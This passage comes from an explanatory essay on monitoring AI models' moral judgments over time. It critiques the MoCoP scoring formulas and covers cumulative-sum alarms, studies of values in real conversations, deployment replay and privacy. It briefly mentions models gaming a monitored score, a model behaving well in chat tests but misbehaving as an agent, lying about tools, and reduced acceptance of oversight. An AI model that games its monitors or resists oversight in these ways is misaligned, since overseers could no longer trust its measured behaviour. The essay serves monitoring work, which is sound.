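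0.30 × lexical integrity + 0.35 × semantic safety + 0.35 × reasoning coherence.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek on 500 generated prompts. The models averaged 0.793 and 0.807, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063). An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would get a similar total, 0.27 + 0.28 + 0.245 = 0.795. MoCoP classed about 40% of each model's answers as safe, 55% as borderline and 4–5% as unsafe.

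The paper's main conclusion is that moral coherence is a stable characteristic of these models, not a short-term fluctuation. It cites the ethical score's correlation of −0.81 with toxicity and near-zero correlation with response time, but neither result supports the conclusion.

### What MoCoP's scores measure

MoCoP calculates reasoning coherence by converting the prompt and the answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how similar the lists are. This shows whether the answer is on topic. If the prompt were the Heinz dilemma, an answer that repeated it word for word would get a perfect score, and "Heinz should steal the drug, because life matters more than property" would probably score about the same as the opposite claim. An answer that raised an important consideration missing from the prompt might lose points.

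The formula for semantic safety is also puzzling:

semantic safety = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.85 × toxicity)).

The toxicity component of the score equals 0.5 when toxicity is 0. If toxicity can't be negative, a harmless answer gets only half marks on this component, and the highest possible overall score is 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.825. The paper reports maximum scores of 0.94 and 1.00, so either the toxicity scale includes negative values or the researchers calculated the scores in some other way.

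The correlation between ethics and toxicity is at least partly built in, assuming that the reported ethical score is the overall score above. Suppose the three parts vary independently and by equal amounts. The correlation between semantic safety and the overall score is then

0.35 ÷ √(0.30² + 0.35² + 0.35²) = 0.60,

so toxicity would correlate with the overall score at about −0.60 even if it had nothing to do with wording or reasoning. If semantic safety varied 1.8 times as much as the other two parts, the built-in correlation would be about −0.81, the figure in the paper. A fairer test would leave toxicity out of the ethical score before correlating the two.

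Response time is the number of seconds a model takes to answer, and the researchers kept it between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds. Knowing whether slower answers are more ethical doesn't help predict whether the model will give the same judgments next month. Elsewhere in the paper, "time" means cycles of the loop, which could all run in one afternoon. The researchers don't report how many cycles they ran or when.

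It also reports "moral consistency above 92%", where consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts, so a model that answered every prompt equally badly would get 100%.

### A stability formula that misses a steady fall

MoCoP does include a measure of change over time:

temporal stability = 1 − average size of the change from one cycle to the next.

If a model's score starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.01 in each of 30 cycles, it ends at 0.50, but its stability is 0.99 because the average change per cycle is only 0.01. A model that alternates between 0.80 and 0.75 and ends where it began has a stability of 0.95, so the formula ranks it as less stable than the first model, which lost more than a third of its score.

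MoCoP's test for "ethical equilibrium" has the same weakness. It checks whether the speed of change is constant, so a score that falls in a straight line passes. The paper reports no values for temporal stability, so this flaw did not affect its results, but it would matter to anyone using MoCoP as a monitor.

The loop also rewrites the scenarios between cycles and adjusts the weights in a related "ethical utility" score, so results can change even when the model has not. Including the same anchor items in every cycle and scoring them with fixed weights would solve both problems.

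### Fixed baselines and cumulative sums

The simplest way to catch a steady fall is to compare every reading with a fixed baseline. Suppose an unchanged model's readings average 0.80 with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.02. An alarm set three SDs below that average goes off when a reading is below 0.74. In the example above, the alarm goes off in the seventh cycle.

A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control, adds up shortfalls that are too small to trigger an alarm individually. To detect falls, the tester calculates

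new sum = previous sum + (baseline − score) ÷ SD − k,

and replaces any negative result with 0. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. It is usually half the size of the change, in SDs, that the tester wants to catch quickly. With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, the steady fall gives these results, ignoring chance variation:

| Cycle | Score | Shortfall in SDs | Cumulative sum |
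|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

The alarm goes off in the sixth cycle, only one cycle earlier than the fixed limit. The chart has a bigger advantage when a score drops slightly and stays there. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of readings before an alarm for charts that watch for both rises and falls:

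| Lasting change | Three-SD limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 38 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Faster detection means more false alarms. Lowering the alarm level from 5 to 4 catches a change of 1 SD in about 8 readings instead of 10, but produces a false alarm every 168 readings instead of every 465. Running more charts also produces more false alarms. A tester who takes daily readings and charts five moral topics separately, with the alarm level at 5, can expect one about every three months.

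After a known update, the tester can start the sum at half the alarm level. This catches a change of 1 SD in about 6 readings, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 readings.

These figures assume that the tester knows the baseline exactly, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes as impractical for generative AI systems. If the baseline is an average of four readings, its standard error is 0.5 SD. An error of that size would cause a false alarm after about 38 readings instead of 465. With 25 baseline readings, the standard error falls to 0.2 SD.

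Settings that work for one model may also fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns, a cumulative-sum rule detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold rule, applied to a different score, detected 11 and 16 respectively, but also gave alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

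Continually updating the baseline is risky. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in simulations that a fixed baseline flagged legitimate learning, while a continually updated one could miss harmful change that was slow enough. For moral judgments, it seems best to keep the baseline fixed until someone has examined and accepted a change, and to keep the old baseline on the chart afterwards.

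A monitor is useful only if confirmed alarms lead to action. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists auditing, human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a feature as possible responses.

### Checking the monitor before using it

Testers should also check that a monitor finds no change when there is none, and that it detects a change they have made deliberately. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this on two models with public weights. Two samples from the same model showed no difference. Kaplan then trained copies of the models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and measured whether the copies became more self-interested, less willing to accept human oversight or more likely to comply with harmful requests.

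The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' answers rather than the judge model, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. In a preliminary run on seven topics, two topics shifted clearly but the overall score did not move. A monitor that tracks only an overall score, as MoCoP's stability formula does, could miss such a change.

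One model could answer with or without reasoning first. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. If users can turn reasoning on or off, the monitor should cover both settings.

### Values in real conversations

A company can study what its model says to users instead of writing questions for it. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended mainly on interpretation rather than facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each answer, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to influence the answer.

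The researchers found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), which means much of the list describes good service more than morality. Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events. It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content.

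This method has two advantages over a test. The conversations are real, so the model is not responding to a test it might recognise, and researchers can find behaviour they did not think to ask about. A few rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", suggested that users might have bypassed Claude's safeguards, and the researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

Rare values are also the hardest to count. A value that appears in 0.01% of conversations would appear in about 31 conversations in this sample. If the labelling model wrongly assigned it to one conversation in a thousand, there would be about 308 false labels. Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show how reliable the labels for rare values are.

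The study also doesn't measure how well Claude reasons. The label "harm prevention" shows that Claude cited harm in an answer, but not whether it weighed the harm sensibly. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* quotes the software engineering researcher Michael Hilton, who thinks the study "says more about humans than it does about the tools", because models learn from many people's viewpoints.

### When the users change

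The values a model expresses depend partly on the user. In conversations where Claude supported the user's values, it expressed one of those same values 20.1% of the time. If different people start using the product, or the same people bring different problems, the counts of expressed values will change even if the model does not.

For example, suppose Claude's answers express "harm prevention" at these rates:

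| Type of conversation | Share in January | Rate in January | Share in February | Rate in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| Harmful request | 5% | 30% | 10% | 24% |

Claude has become less likely to mention harm when someone makes a harmful request, even though the overall rate rises from 3.4% to 4.2%. That rise could be mistaken for growing concern about harm. If February had the same mix of conversations as January, its rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 24% = 3.1%, slightly below January's 3.4%.

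Anthropic's next study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), made adjustments of this kind. It compared three models across 20 languages using 309,815 conversations. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones, identified four axes, including deference versus caution and warmth versus rigor, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. According to The Decoder, the four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remained after these controls.

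Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 SDs towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 SDs towards deference. With around 100,000 conversations per model, this gap of 0.38 SDs is far larger than chance would produce, but it is small compared with the variation between individual conversations. If positions on the axis follow a normal distribution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Unmeasured differences between the two models' users may also explain some of the gap.

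The two rounds used different methods, so they can't serve as two waves of one study. The first sampled ordinary traffic, and the labelling model named values without a fixed list. The second sampled the languages equally and used a fixed list of 339 values. A difference between the rounds could come from either change, or from the new models. To turn this research into monitoring, Anthropic would need to repeat one procedure at regular intervals with the same labelling model.

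Another way to regain control is to replay old conversations to a new model and study its next answer, which keeps the users and topics the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI, used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately challenging prompts. The study tracked 20 behaviours, including lying about tools, but did not measure the quality of moral reasoning. Still, a company could replay the same archive of moral conversations to every new version. The method covers only the new model's next answer, because the user never replied to it.

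### Privacy, access and cost

People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and crimes, so the conversations most useful for studying moral reasoning are often among the most private. In Anthropic's studies, researchers do not read the conversations. Claude extracts the relevant features, leaves out personal details, removes features that appear in only a few conversations and checks the rest again. These steps reduce the risk, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) found that private information could still leak and that the built-in check missed even major leaks.

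Privacy protection also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to check. The groups therefore tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

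Few outsiders get even this much access. OpenAI says that companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers, so the best evidence often stays with the developer. The pilot included no data from business or API customers, according to Anthropic's appendix, so it could not show how Claude judges moral questions inside a company's own hiring or medical software.

Asking a fixed set of questions avoids most of these privacy problems and is fairly cheap. In the thinking-mode study, 3,000 calls cost $30, so a test of that size would cost about $11,000 a year if run daily and about $1,600 if run weekly. Labelling real conversations takes much more computation, since marking 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations requires about 105 million judgments. Anthropic also found its pilot slow and expensive to run. Any monitor also needs staff to investigate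 its alarms.

### Training towards the monitored score

A developer who watches a score every day will be tempted to improve it directly. The MoCoP paper presents the system as a tool for evaluation only, but later suggests connecting it to training. A model trained on its reasoning coherence score could earn points by restating the question. Its score would rise steadily while its advice became less useful.

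This has happened with other tests. Kaplan describes earlier research in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. Anthropic proposes to adjust Claude's training and then use its value axes to check whether Claude's expressed values shift as intended. That is a reasonable experiment, but if the company repeatedly trained Claude to improve its profile, the profile would no longer be independent evidence of good values.

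A developer can inflate the score without training on the test. Suppose a company picks the highest scorer from 20 equally good candidate versions, using a test with a standard error of 2 points. That version will score about 3.7 points above the average by luck, and will probably score lower when the company tests it again.

The best protection against training a model towards the monitor is a second measure that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. It should differ from the monitor in form as well as wording, for instance by placing moral problems inside ordinary tasks. Ideally, a separate team would run it and give the developers only occasional results. If the monitor's score keeps rising while the second measure stays flat, the developers have probably trained towards the monitor.

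### When continuous monitoring is worth it

Constant measurement does not always find a change sooner. Suppose a tester can either ask a few questions every day or save them all for one large test a month. The monthly result averages 30 times as many answers, so its standard error is √30 = 5.5 times smaller. If both methods have the same rate of false alarms, one every 465 days, the average delays are:

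| Lasting change, in SDs of a daily reading | Daily cumulative sum | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 days | 15 days |
| 1 | 10 days | 15 days |
| 0.5 | 38 days | 22 days |

With these settings, daily measurement detects large changes much faster than monthly testing, but it detects the smallest change more slowly. A smaller k would narrow that gap. The comparison assumes that variation comes only from random sampling of answers. If the service itself varies from day to day, a monthly test should be spread over several days.

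Continuous monitoring is therefore most useful when a large change could do harm quickly and someone is ready to respond. A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice to millions of people is a good candidate, especially if the company often changes its system prompt, memory or routing. Even a dated API version can change, as GPT-4o's answers to the trolley prompt did within nine days. Such a service could usefully combine a small set of fixed questions every day, a larger test every month and occasional analysis of real conversations.

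Re-testing after each change to the weights, software or instructions, with an occasional scheduled check, is enough for a model with public weights that runs on the user's own computer with memory off. It is also enough for a research team that wants to compare successive releases.

For people, experience sampling already provides frequent measurement of passing states, and moral development is too slow to need it.
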